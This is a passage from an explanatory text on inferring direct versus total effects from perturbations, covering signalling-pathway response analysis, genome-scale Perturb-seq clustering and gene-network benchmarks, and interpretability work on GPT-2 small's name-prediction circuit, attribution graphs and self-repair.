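The trouble is that noise does not shrink along with the responses. Suppose the experimenter reads ERK's response to the push on Raf as 0.15 instead of 0.1. The equations for ERK become

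0.15 = 0.1r₃₁ + 0.1r₃₂

0.1 = −0.9r₃₁ + 0.1r₃₂

where r₃₁ is the direct effect of Raf on ERK and r₃₂ is that of MEK. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives r₃₁ = 0.05, so r₃₂ is 1.45 instead of 1. With g = 0.5, the same error of 0.05 would have given an r₃₂ of about 1.03. A larger push would help, provided the system still responded in proportion.

Strong feedback may also remove the steady state that MRA needs. If the three proteins respond equally fast, any g above 8 makes their activities oscillate instead of settling, so the example with g = 9 works only if the proteins respond at sufficiently different speeds.

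### Perfect adaptation

As g increases, the total response approaches zero. In some systems, the response reaches exactly zero with feedback of ordinary strength, because the feedback keeps building until it cancels the disturbance. This is called *perfect adaptation*.

Suppose that ERK's normal activity is 1 and that ERK acts on Raf through an unmeasured inhibitor. The cell makes the inhibitor at a rate equal to ERK's activity and removes it at a constant rate of 1. If I is the amount of inhibitor, then

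dI/dt = ERK − 1

The inhibitor accumulates when ERK is above 1 and declines when ERK is below 1, so it is steady only when ERK is exactly 1. ERK therefore returns to 1 after any lasting perturbation that the inhibitor can counteract.

After a push on Raf, all three kinases return to their original activities, and only the inhibitor has changed. An experimenter who measured the kinases at steady state would conclude that the push had failed or that Raf had no influence. Pushes on MEK and ERK also leave ERK unchanged, so the ERK row of the response matrix is zero and the matrix has no inverse. MEK's effect on ERK therefore can't be identified from these data, even with exact measurements.

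Measuring the inhibitor as well would reveal the compensation, but standard MRA would still fail because it requires each module to have a stable steady state when the others are held fixed. If the experimenter held ERK slightly above 1, the inhibitor would increase without limit.

### What time courses add

ERK does respond in a system with perfect adaptation, but only temporarily. Measurements taken soon after the push would show its activity rising before the inhibitor brings it back down. Early responses generally reflect direct effects more than later ones do, because a signal takes time to pass through each intermediate part and to return through a feedback loop.

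We can see this in the chain of three kinases. Suppose that each protein, with its inputs fixed, covers about 63% of the distance to its new level in one minute. Raf responds first to a steady one-unit push on Raf, followed by MEK and then ERK. After six seconds, Raf has risen by 0.095, MEK by 0.005 and ERK by about 0.0002. These values are almost the same whether g is 0.5 or 9, because the feedback has barely begun. However, the effects on MEK and ERK are still so small that even a little noise can hide them.

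*Network inference from perturbation time course data* (Sarmah, Smith and colleagues, 2022) presents a version of MRA that uses the whole time course. The experimenter applies a stimulus and measures every part repeatedly, first with no perturbation and then with each part perturbed in turn. A network of n parts therefore needs n perturbation time courses and one control.

Unlike standard MRA, the method also estimates how strongly each part affects itself, so there are n² unknown effects at each point in time. The control provides n equations, and each perturbation provides n − 1, because the method discards the perturbed part's own equation. With n perturbations, the total is n + n(n − 1) = n² equations, which is just enough. Discarding those equations means the experimenter doesn't have to know exactly how a drug acts on its target.

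Again, having enough equations did not guarantee accurate estimates. Sarmah and colleagues simulated a network of two parts and sampled it at 11 times. Solving the equations directly worked well without noise. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 to 1, however, the estimates varied by more than ten times the size of the true values, and the signs of the estimates were unreliable. The method is sensitive to noise because it uses rates of change, which are calculated from small differences between noisy measurements.

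The team solved this by fitting the entire curves with least squares. For each guess at the connection strengths, a computer calculates how the network would behave over time and compares the result with the data. This recovered the two-part network accurately from the same noisy data.

They then tested the fitting method on 50 random networks with two parts and 50 with three, using complete inhibition as the perturbation. With only three time points and a signal-to-noise ratio of 2 to 1, it still classified more than 85% of the effects correctly in the two-part networks and more than 70% in the three-part networks. Seven to 11 evenly spaced time points gave reasonable results in the cases they studied. Strong connections were easier to classify than weak ones.

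These random networks were linear, and the team could choose measurement times that covered the whole response. Results from more realistic models were mixed. Biologists often use such methods on signalling networks, but Sarmah and colleagues found that these networks could be inferred robustly only under quite restricted conditions. In a simulated gene network, partly reducing a gene's activity was often more informative than removing it completely. This may be because complete removal can push the other genes into a range where they barely respond to one another. Mekedem and colleagues' results are consistent with this, but the DREAM4 results are not.

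Time courses also don't solve the problem that Prabakaran and colleagues found. ERK has to bind to MEK before MEK can phosphorylate it, so sequestration begins at least as early as the regulatory effect. If an experimenter added ERK, free active MEK would start to fall immediately, and in an early measurement this would look like direct repression.

Nouri (2026), in *Fundamental Dynamical Units for Physics-Informed Structural Inference*, tries to make better use of both the time course and the choice of perturbations. The method starts from the smallest network in which direct and indirect effects can be confused. This network has three parts, so A can act on C both directly and through B.

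If every pair among three parts has at least one connection, each pair can be connected in eight ways, four with a single arrow (two directions and two signs) and four with arrows both ways. This gives 8³ = 512 possible wirings. Nouri shows that each can be assembled from at most two of the 64 patterns that have only one arrow per pair. Six more patterns represent parts that activate or inhibit themselves.

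The method uses these 70 patterns as building blocks for larger networks. If a pattern has two routes between the same parts, its wiring shows which combinations of perturbations would affect the routes differently. A neural network then learns the rates of change from the time courses, with those rates constrained by a wiring made of the building blocks.

Nouri gives another reason to measure the response before it settles. A real connection may be almost undetectable at a particular steady state. In the earlier example of Y = X/(1 + X), the strength of the connection falls from 0.5 at X = 1 to about 0.01 at X = 100. An experimenter who measured only at X = 100 might conclude that X does not act on Y. During a time course, X may pass through lower values at which the connection is easy to detect. Nouri has demonstrated the method only on synthetic networks with known wiring.

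## Genome-wide screens in human cells: grouping genes by their responses

Biologists struggle to work out how even a few purified proteins affect one another, and a human cell uses thousands of genes. Many of these genes have no known function, so just learning which ones have the same effect when a cell loses them would be useful. In *Mapping information-rich genotype-phenotype landscapes with genome-scale Perturb-seq*, Replogle, Saunders and colleagues (2022) tried this for nearly every active gene in one type of human cell.

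Their method, *Perturb-seq*, perturbs many genes at once across a mixed population of cells, then examines each cell separately. A cell uses a gene by copying it into RNA, so the amount of RNA shows how active the gene is. The team used viruses to put two guide RNAs for the same gene into each cell. The guides lead a disabled form of the gene-editing protein Cas9 to that gene, where it blocks the copying. Unlike ordinary gene editing, this does not cut the DNA, so it avoids a damage response that would change the activity of other genes. Sequencing each cell's guides and its own RNA then shows which gene was turned down and how the others responded.

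The main screen targeted 9,866 genes in K562 cells, a human leukaemia line, and sampled the cells after eight days. Two smaller screens mainly targeted genes that most cells need to survive, one in K562 cells after six days and the other in RPE1 cells, a non-cancerous line from the retina, after seven days. The three screens produced more than 2.5 million usable cells, with a median of over 100 per perturbation. The median knockdown reduced the target gene's RNA by 85.5% in K562 cells and 91.6% in RPE1 cells, far more than the small changes that MRA assumes.

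### From RNA counts to response profiles

The team turned the sequencing data into a response matrix in four steps:

1. Count the RNA molecules from each gene in each cell. Discard poor-quality cells and those with guides for more than one gene.
2. Rescale every cell's counts to the same total, so that a cell does not look more active just because the sequencing captured more of its RNA.
3. Compare each count with those in control cells, whose guides match no human gene. If x is the rescaled count, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation in control cells from the same batch, the score is z = (x − μ)/σ.
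4. Average the scores over all the cells with the same target.

Suppose a gene has a mean count of 10 in control cells and a standard deviation of 4. A perturbed cell with a count of 2 scores −2. Scores from single cells are noisy, but averaging 100 cells reduces the random error to about a tenth.

Only 31% of the knockdowns in the main screen detectably changed the cells' overall gene activity, compared with 2% of the controls. To group the perturbations, the team kept the 1,973 that changed the activity of at least 50 genes, had at least 25 usable cells and, where they could measure it, reduced the target gene's RNA by at least 30%. They described each perturbation by the responses of 2,319 genes that reacted strongly or varied widely. They set the target gene's own response to zero so that the direct drop in its RNA would not affect the comparison.

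The resulting matrix has 2,319 rows and 1,973 columns. The main analysis compared the columns to group genes by what happens when a cell loses them. The team also compared the rows and found 38 groups of genes whose activity rises and falls together across perturbations.

### Clusters and known protein complexes

The team measured the similarity of two knockdowns by the *correlation* between their profiles. If x_k and y_k are the responses of gene k to the two knockdowns, and x̄ and ȳ are the average responses, the correlation is

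r = Σ(x_k − x̄)(y_k − ȳ) / √[Σ(x_k − x̄)² · Σ(y_k − ȳ)²]

The correlation between two profiles is 1 if they have the same shape, near 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The profiles (1, −2, 4) and (2, −4, 8) have a correlation of 1, although the second is twice as strong. Correlation suited the screen because knockdowns of related genes often differed in strength.

The team then clustered the knockdowns with an algorithm called HDBSCAN, which links items at progressively looser similarity cut-offs and keeps the groups that persist over a range of cut-offs. They required at least four members per cluster. The algorithm left many knockdowns unassigned because they had no neighbours close enough. It found 63 clusters, but the main text reports 64, probably because the team added one by hand.

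To check whether similar profiles reflect a shared function, Replogle and colleagues used CORUM, a database of experimentally confirmed protein complexes. The 1,973 genes included at least two thirds of the members of each of 327 complexes, which gave 14,165 pairs of genes whose proteins belong to the same complex. The median correlation was 0.61 for these pairs and 0.10 for all possible pairs. Gene pairs with high correlations also tended to have high confidence scores in STRING, the database that Mekedem and colleagues used to check MRA.

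This is strong evidence that the profiles carry information about function, but a high correlation does not show that two proteins share a complex. The 14,165 pairs of known partners are less than 1% of the 1.9 million possible pairs. Their median correlation is 0.61, so about 7,000 of them have a higher one. If just 1% of the other pairs also had correlations above 0.61, that would add about 19,000 pairs, and most highly correlated pairs would not be known partners.

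The team therefore tested some of the predictions in new experiments. The ribosome, which makes proteins, has two halves, and the team chose ten poorly understood genes whose profiles resembled those of genes that form or help build one of them. Nine of the ten knockdowns disrupted ribosome production, and in every case the affected half was the one predicted from the clustering.

### Placing an unknown gene in a complex

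The most detailed test concerned C7orf26, a gene with no known function. Its profile resembled those of some members of Integrator, a complex of proteins that helps cells finish copying genes into RNA. Integrator also helps make the small nuclear RNAs that cells need for *splicing*, the removal of unwanted stretches from newly copied RNA.

The 14 core members of Integrator fell into several groups, although Replogle and colleagues had expected them to have similar profiles. INTS1, 2, 5, 7 and 8 formed a tight cluster, which correlated weakly with INTS6 and INTS12. INTS3, 4, 9 and 11 clustered with genes that regulate splicing. INTS10, 13 and 14 formed a separate cluster with C7orf26. The first two clusters matched parts of the complex that other researchers had seen in its structure, and earlier biochemical work had found that INTS10, 13 and 14 bind to one another.

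To find out whether C7orf26 belonged with those three proteins, the team did several experiments:

- Reducing C7orf26 made the INTS10 protein less stable.
- When they pulled INTS10 out of a cell extract, C7orf26 came with it, along with INTS13 and INTS14.
- When they made cells produce large amounts of all four proteins, they could purify them as one stable complex.

The team also found that reducing the members of the two larger clusters disrupted splicing and the production of small nuclear RNAs, whereas reducing INTS10, INTS13 or C7orf26 did not cause substantial defects in either. They concluded that the four proteins form a separate module of Integrator and proposed renaming C7orf26 as INTS15. The clustering had suggested which proteins to test together, and biochemical experiments showed that they bind to one another.

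### Recovering wiring from the same screens

The 1,973 strong knockdowns allow about 3.9 million directed connections. *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) is a public test of how well existing methods recover connections between genes from such screens. It uses two data sets, one with 622 genes perturbed across 162,751 K562 cells and the other with 383 genes perturbed across 162,733 RPE1 cells. Each includes more than 10,000 unperturbed cells. A method returns a list of directed connections, which the benchmark scores partly on cells withheld from the method.

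Nobody knows the true connections between the genes, so the benchmark compares the inferred connections with databases and with the held-back cells. The databases are a poor substitute for the truth. Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues (2025) report in the published version, *A large-scale benchmark for network inference from single-cell perturbation data*, that only 39% of the CORUM database's links in K562 cells and 20% in RPE1 cells showed a significant effect of one gene on the other.

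The comparison with held-back cells uses two scores. For each predicted connection from A to B, the *Wasserstein distance* measures how far perturbing A moves the distribution of B's activity. If every cell's value shifts by the same amount, the distance equals the size of that shift. The benchmark averages this distance over all predicted connections, and a higher average is better. Among pairs with no predicted path from A to B, the *false omission rate* is the share in which perturbing A significantly changes B, and a lower rate is better.

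*The CausalBench challenge* (Chevalley, Sackett-Sanders and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges that neither score separates direct from indirect effects. Suppose A acts on B and B acts on C, each with strength 1.5, so A's total effect on C is 2.25. For perturbations of one unit, the correct network has an average distance of 1.5. Adding a false direct connection from A to C raises the average to 1.75 and leaves the false omission rate at zero, so the wrong network scores better.

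These are the results in K562 cells for two older methods that use only unperturbed cells, one older method that also uses perturbed cells, and two newer ones:

| Method | Uses perturbed cells | Average distance | False omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GES | No | 0.160 | 0.185 |
| GRNBoost | No | 0.132 | 0.122 |
| GIES | Yes | 0.155 | 0.182 |
| Guanlab (5,000 connections) | Yes | 0.386 | 0.142 |
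| Mean Difference (5,000 connections) | Yes | 0.442 | 0.134 |

GES searches for the network that best explains the unperturbed cells, and GIES extends the search to perturbed cells. The extra data barely changed the scores in K562 cells, and both scores were slightly worse in RPE1 cells. The 2022 study also found that older methods that used perturbation data did not outperform those that ignored it, although such data usually help in simulations.

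Chevalley and colleagues suggest several reasons. Many of the methods could not handle all the genes at once, so the team had to divide the genes into subsets and infer a network for each. Many also assume that a network has no feedback loops, or that the data include every common cause of the measured genes, and these assumptions may not hold in a cell.

### What later results changed

In the 2023 challenge, researchers tried to make better use of the perturbations, and the winning methods did much better than older ones. According to Chevalley and colleagues, Guanlab and Mean Difference improved as they received data on more perturbed genes, and they still beat the older methods overall with only a quarter of the perturbations. The earlier finding that perturbation data do not help therefore no longer holds for the best methods.

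However, their success is weaker evidence about wiring. Mean Difference measures how much the average activity of each gene changes when another gene is perturbed, and predicts a connection for each of the largest changes, which are the largest entries of the response matrix. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is never smaller than the difference between their averages, so a method that selects large differences will score well on that distance. Chevalley and colleagues note that several connections Mean Difference predicted for the gene RUVBL1 are probably indirect.

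Sprengel and Velten (2026), in *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*, tested six methods on real cells and on simulated ones, which let them check some of the answers. With ten simulated genes and no measurement noise, two methods designed to infer causal wiring, AVICI and DCDI, scored 0.92 and 0.90 out of 1. Mean Difference, which lost accuracy by including indirect effects, scored 0.80. With 40 simulated genes and realistic measurement noise, AVICI and DCDI did much worse and Mean Difference came out ahead.

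Sprengel and Velten's real data came from melanoma cells. Mean Difference tended to score highest again, while on randomly chosen sets of genes, many of the other methods did little better than random guessing. When they used all 221 perturbed genes, the networks from any two methods shared at most 4.8% of their combined connections. Perturbations can therefore reveal the connections between genes under good conditions, but current methods do not reliably recover them at the noise levels and scale of real screens.

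Other researchers have tried to make the problem smaller. *Interpretable Neural ODEs for Gene Regulatory Network Discovery under Perturbations* (Lin, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that routes all effects between genes through a limited number of modules, which it learns along with the connections. For 1,000 genes and 50 modules, this reduces the number of connection strengths from 1,000,000 to 100,000. In simulations of 100 genes, DCDI and another older method inferred the connections slightly more accurately. *Large-scale causal discovery using interventional data sheds light on gene network structure* (Brown, Tokolyi and colleagues, 2025) infers a network of 788 genes from the genome-wide screen, using a method that favours few connections. The paper describes the network's overall shape, which does not establish that any particular connection is real.

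Researchers have also used models to predict the results of perturbations missing from the data. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* reports that adding such predictions lowered the false omission rate of leading CausalBench methods. Alwani and Wang, in *Virtual Cell Models Inflate Perturbation Effect Sizes*, tested predictions from four other models and concluded that these predictions exaggerate the responses and make the connections between genes harder to recover.

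### DREAM5 and pooled predictions

Disagreement between methods is an old problem. DREAM5, which followed DREAM4 in 2010, gave teams four tables of gene activity. One table was simulated, and the others included real data from the bacterium *E. coli* and from yeast. *TIGRESS*, a paper by one of the teams, explains that they had to rank possible connections without seeing the true network. The main results of DREAM5 appeared in 2012.

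The performance of the 35 methods varied widely with the data, but combining their predictions worked well, as it had in earlier DREAM competitions. *Data- and knowledge-based modeling of gene regulatory networks* reports that pooled networks in DREAM2 did about as well as the best individual entries, even when the pool included weak ones. Since no method was best in every competition, pooling meant that researchers didn't have to guess which one to trust.

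Pooling a few methods can be enough. *ComHub* used the DREAM5 entries to predict how many outgoing connections each regulatory gene has. Pooling all 35 methods gave a correlation with the accepted answer of 0.71 for the simulated network and 0.38 for *E. coli*. Pools of six randomly chosen methods reached, on average, 90% of the best correlation for the simulated network and 85% for *E. coli*.

Pooling the results of several methods helps when the methods make different mistakes, because these tend to cancel out. It cannot remove a mistake that most of the methods share, such as treating a strong indirect effect as a direct one.

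### Why grouping tolerates noise and gaps

Grouping works better than wiring on these screens partly because it does not invert the response matrix, a step that can turn a small measurement error into a false connection. Noise does affect correlations, but in a more predictable way. If S is the variance of the true responses within each profile and N is the variance of independent noise, then

measured correlation ≈ true correlation × S/(S + N)

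If N is half of S, a true correlation of 0.9 between two profiles falls to a measured correlation of about 0.6, which is still far higher than that of an unrelated pair.

Random scatter around this value is small because each correlation is computed from 2,319 responses. Many genes respond together, so the responses are not all independent, but even if they held only as much information as 100 independent measurements, the typical error in a correlation of 0.6 would be about 0.06.

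The two K562 screens support this argument. Replogle and colleagues compared the profiles of the same knockdowns at six and eight days and found a median correlation of only 0.50. When they compared how closely pairs of knockdowns clustered in each screen, the correlation was 0.82. The relationships between knockdowns therefore reproduced better than the profiles. The screens used the same type of cell and similar guides, so their agreement does not rule out errors common to both.

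Missing perturbations also cause fewer problems for this method. The similarity of two knockdowns depends only on their own columns, so leaving out a third knockdown does not change it. In the Raf, MEK and ERK example, by contrast, the connections into Raf and ERK could not be determined without perturbing MEK. Replogle and colleagues could drop about four fifths of their perturbations before clustering and still compare the rest.

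### When a shared response hides the differences

Different kinds of damage can trigger the same general response, which may then dominate the correlation between profiles. Suppose two knockdowns produce the same stress response plus unrelated specific responses, and the stress response is three times as large as each specific one. In each profile, the shared part then contributes 9 units of variance and the specific part 1, so the correlation is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9 and the two knockdowns look nearly identical.

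Replogle and colleagues found a clear example in *mitochondria*, the parts of the cell that supply most of its energy. They compared 268 knockdowns of genes whose proteins work there. The genes in the nucleus, where most of a cell's genes are, responded in much the same way whichever part of the mitochondria the knockdown disrupted. The response often included a stress programme that cells use for several kinds of damage.

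Mitochondria also have a few genes of their own, including 13 that encode proteins. When the team clustered the knockdowns by their effects on these 13 genes alone, the groups matched the protein complexes. A classifier trained to identify the affected complex was right 64% of the time using the mitochondrial genes and 25% using nuclear genes. A small set of informative measurements therefore worked better than a large set dominated by a shared response. A shared response can also obscure the differences between attention heads in a transformer.

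Slow growth might also make profiles look alike, since knockdowns that changed gene activity more tended to slow growth more. Subtracting the response shared across profiles can help, but it may remove real information if that shared response is what the genes have in common.

Averaging over cells can also hide similarities between genes. Without the gene TTK, dividing cells distribute their chromosomes incorrectly, and each cell may gain or lose different ones. The team found abnormal chromosomes in 76% of RPE1 cells with reduced TTK, compared with 2% of unperturbed cells. Genes whose loss causes this instability were only loosely connected in the clustering, because their shared effect was to increase variation between cells rather than to change the average consistently.

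### Clusters are partly a choice

The number of clusters depends on the settings. INTS10, INTS13, INTS14 and C7orf26 form a cluster of four, the smallest size the team allowed, so a minimum of five would have ruled out a cluster of just these genes. The algorithm also split one complex, eIF3, between two neighbouring clusters. When the team grouped the rows of the matrix, their first attempt found few clusters, so they transformed the data and changed the settings, and ended up with 38.

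HDBSCAN also puts each knockdown in at most one cluster, although a gene may have several roles. INTS3, 4, 9 and 11 belong to the Integrator complex but clustered with splicing regulators. Both groupings are useful, and a method that allowed overlapping clusters could keep both.

Results from one cell type may not apply to another. The median correlation between profiles of the same knockdown in K562 and RPE1 cells was only 0.23, and the relationships between knockdowns also differed considerably. Some of the similarities may come from faulty targeting, since about 7.5% of perturbations also turned down a neighbouring gene. The screens used a single pair of guides for most genes, so such errors could not be checked routinely. The ribosome experiments included this check by testing two guides separately.

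Even an accurate cluster does not show that its genes' proteins physically interact. If gene A affects the rest of the cell only through gene B, turning down either one will produce nearly the same profile, as if their proteins formed one complex. Splicing regulators and part of Integrator probably clustered together because splicing needs the small nuclear RNAs that Integrator helps to make. Conversely, proteins in the same complex can have different profiles, as in Integrator, whose subunits fell into three groups.

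## Name prediction in GPT-2 small: direct effects, total effects and self-repair

Replogle and colleagues needed biochemical experiments to find out which proteins in a cluster bind to one another. Researchers studying a transformer can measure its connections directly, because they can change one component's output and choose which other components receive the change. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) did this in *Interpretability in the Wild* to find out how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

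GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. It calculates a score called a *logit* for every possible next token, then converts the logits into probabilities. To measure performance, Wang and colleagues subtracted the logit of the wrong name from that of the correct one. The difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates. A difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The model preferred the correct name in 99.3% of the sentences.

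### Patching

In *activation patching*, a researcher runs the network on one text but replaces one component's output with the output it gave on another text. Wang and colleagues took the replacement outputs from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, none repeated. Patching a head this way removes its information about the repeated name and keeps most of its other information. If the logit difference falls, the head contributed to the prediction. The change can affect every later component, so the fall measures the head's total effect.

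*Path patching* also controls which paths the change can take. To measure a head's direct effect on the logits, the team held all the other heads at their original outputs, so the change could reach the logits only through the residual stream and the MLPs. A direct effect here is one that passes through no other attention head, much as a direct effect in MRA passes through no other measured module.

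The team removed a head altogether by replacing its output with the average of that output over the sentences with three names. Setting the output to zero gave noisier results, perhaps because later components depend on the head's usual output.

### How the model finds "Mary"

Working backwards from the logits, the team used path patching to find three heads late in the network with a large positive direct effect. The team called them name movers because, at the end of the sentence, they attend mainly to "Mary", meaning that they draw information from its position, and copy the name to the output. To check that these heads copy names in general, the team passed the vectors for many names through each head's weights. The original name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

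The next step was to find the heads that determine where the name movers attend, by patching only the paths into that calculation. This led to four more heads, and repeating the step led to the heads that detect the repeated name. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | What its heads do |
|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first and pass on its position |
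| Previous-token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the next position |
| Induction heads | Use that copy to detect the repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | Carry this information to the end of the sentence and reduce the name movers' attention to "John" |
| Name movers | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name movers | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
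| Backup name movers | Copy "Mary" when a researcher removes the name movers |

When the team removed every head outside the circuit, the logit difference fell by only 0.46. The circuit therefore achieves 87% of the full model's performance, a measure called *faithfulness*. The team left all the MLPs in place, and the model cannot do the task without them, so the circuit describes only part of the computation.

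The team also tested a prediction based on the wiring. If the model rejects whichever name appears twice, repeating "Mary" in an extra sentence should make it prefer the wrong name more often. Adding that sentence raised the rate from 0.7% to 23%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was only 0.4%.

High faithfulness does not show that a circuit is complete. A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and checked whether the two still behaved alike. The two stayed similar when the heads removed were random sets or whole classes. But a search for the worst cases found sets whose removal left a gap between the two of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The full model evidently has ways of predicting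 "Mary" that the circuit lacks.

### Adding up the routes

Path patching gives direct effects, and some algebra turns them into total effects. Number the components in the order in which they run, and let A_ij be the direct effect of component j on component i. If a researcher pushes the components by the amounts in p, the change in each one is its own push plus whatever arrives from the others:

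x = Ax + p

Solving for x gives x = (I − A)⁻¹p, where I is the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The total effects are therefore

R = (I − A)⁻¹ = I + A + A² + A³ + ...

This is the MRA equation rR = −P again, with r = A − I and pushes of one unit. A adds the effects that cross one connection, A² adds those that cross two, and so on. In the earlier chain with strengths of 0.5 and 0.8, the only non-zero entry of A² is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and all higher powers are zero.

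The sum has infinitely many terms in a cell with feedback, such as the positive loop that turned a push of one unit into ten, but only finitely many in a single pass through a transformer, because no component acts on an earlier one. GPT-2 small has 24 stages if we count each layer's attention heads as one stage and its MLP as another. No route can cross more than 23 connections, so A²⁴ is zero.

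Several of the biologists' difficulties therefore disappear. Researchers don't have to wait for a steady state, the inverse always exists, and a component cannot weaken its own response through feedback. Runs are also exactly repeatable, so there is no measurement noise to amplify, although results still vary from text to text.

Feedback returns when the model generates more than one token. Each new token becomes part of the next input, so a head in the last layer can influence the first layer of the next pass. If an ablation changes "Mary" to "John", all later tokens may change too.

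Even within one pass, A holds only for small changes around one state of the network. Its entries are slopes, and they differ from text to text.

### Attribution graphs

Researchers can also calculate direct effects without running a separate patching experiment for each one. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced *attribution graphs*, which show the steps behind a single predicted token. The Anthropic team wanted parts with clearer meanings than MLP neurons, so they trained a substitute for the MLPs made of *features*, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest substitute for an 18-layer model had 10 million features. With it in place, the model's top prediction stayed the same on about half of the test prompts.

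For the graph of a particular prompt, the team makes the substitute match the original exactly by adding back whatever the features fail to reproduce. They also hold two things at their values from the original run: how much each position attends to the others, and the numbers that rescale the residual stream. The input to each feature is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the added-back errors. Feature s contributes

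A_s→t = a_s w_s→t

to feature t, where a_s is the activity of s and w_s→t is the slope of the connection. If a_s is 2 and the slope is 0.3, the contribution is 0.6. The slope comes from the weights and the fixed attention, so it takes no experiment to find.

A full graph may have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Removing the less influential parts typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The team groups the remaining features by hand into "supernodes". In one prompt, the model had to complete an acronym for a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group". Three features responded to "Digital" in different cases and contexts, but only the initial D mattered, so the team treated them as one.

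Some supernodes contain features that are active in similar contexts, while others contain features with similar connections. Ameisen and colleagues tried to group the features automatically by clustering, but no method produced all the groups they needed. Knowing the direct effects is therefore not enough to determine which parts belong together.

The graphs also don't explain why the model attends where it does. In the name-prediction circuit, the S-inhibition heads work by changing the name movers' attention, so a graph with fixed attention would miss their main contribution. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to explain attention in terms of features and added these explanations to the graphs. According to Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research, several groups have reimplemented attribution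 graphs and reproduced many of the original findings.

Ameisen and colleagues check their graphs by perturbing features in the original model. For example, when they reversed the features for a number ending in 6 while a model was adding 36 and 59, the answer changed from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, as expected from a graph in which separate routes carry the last digit and the approximate size. The results generally agreed with the graphs, with some deviations. But the team kept attention fixed in these experiments too, so they could not detect effects that work by changing attention.

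### When the main heads are missing

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers by removing all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, and path patching in the altered model identified eight other heads that now contributed directly to the answer. In the intact model, four of these heads behaved much like name movers, while the others copied both names or only "John".

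In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the name movers on their own prompts, which lowered the logit difference by 0.28 from 2.57. The direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the team also froze the backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response accounted for part of the recovery.

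Wang and colleagues suspected that backups result from *dropout*, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and may help it tolerate their loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed that backups can form without dropout by studying a 7-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained without it. They gave the model 1,209 prompts to complete with facts, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played.

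The team removed one layer's attention output or MLP output at a time. The total effect of a removal was usually smaller than its direct effect, even though damage can spread to later layers. This happened for two reasons. A later attention layer often contributed more after the removal, which the team called the Hydra effect. Some later MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less. These changes were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

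Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same thing in ordinary text, removing single heads from several families of models. They defined

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on the tokens where their direct effect was largest, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the original effect, so the model did better without the head. On average the repair was incomplete, so Rushing and Nanda think most important heads would still look important after ablation, although borderline ones might be wrongly included or excluded.

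One possible explanation for backups is that several heads can do the same job. The first to do it also signals that it is done, and without that signal a later head does it instead. In support of this idea, Rushing and Nanda found that the backup heads began to copy names when they received the input that normally goes to the name movers. But some basic heads, such as induction heads, seemed to have no replacements.

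### A backup that a small push misses

A small example shows why self-repair matters for the choice of perturbation. Let the output be a + b, where b is a backup equal to max(0, 2 − a). In the intact network, a is 3 and b is 0, so the output is 3.

| | a | b | Output | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| a lowered by 0.1 | 2.9 | 0 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| a lowered by 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
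| a removed | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| a removed, b frozen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Reducing a by 0.1 lowers the output by 0.1, so extrapolating from this small perturbation gives a drop of 3 when a is removed. Removing a lowers the output by only 1, because b rises to 2. The predicted drop of 3 is a's direct effect, which a researcher can confirm by removing a while b is frozen. It measures what a contributes in the intact network, while the drop of 1 measures how much worse the network does without a.

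Neither perturbation of a shows that b exists unless the researcher also records how b responds when a is removed. Removing b alone does no damage because b is already 0. Removing both does 3 units of damage, three times the sum of the damage from removing each alone. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues found that removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Santos and colleagues reduced similar proteins in pairs for the same reason.

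Without measurement noise, researchers can measure the effects of small perturbations precisely, but these measurements still won't reveal components that respond only to large perturbations.

### Normalisation as a shared resource

Some self-repair comes from *normalisation* rather than from a backup component. Before calculating the logits, a transformer normalises the residual stream by dividing it by a measure of its overall size. If an ablation makes the stream smaller, the divisor shrinks too, so all the other contributions to the logits grow. This shared divisor couples the components, much as competition for the same enzyme couples proteins in a cell.

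Rushing and Nanda write the change in the correct token's logit, when no other component reacts, as

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

where S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and removing the head makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The change is then 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. A change of about 2% in the divisor has hidden almost 40% of the head's effect.

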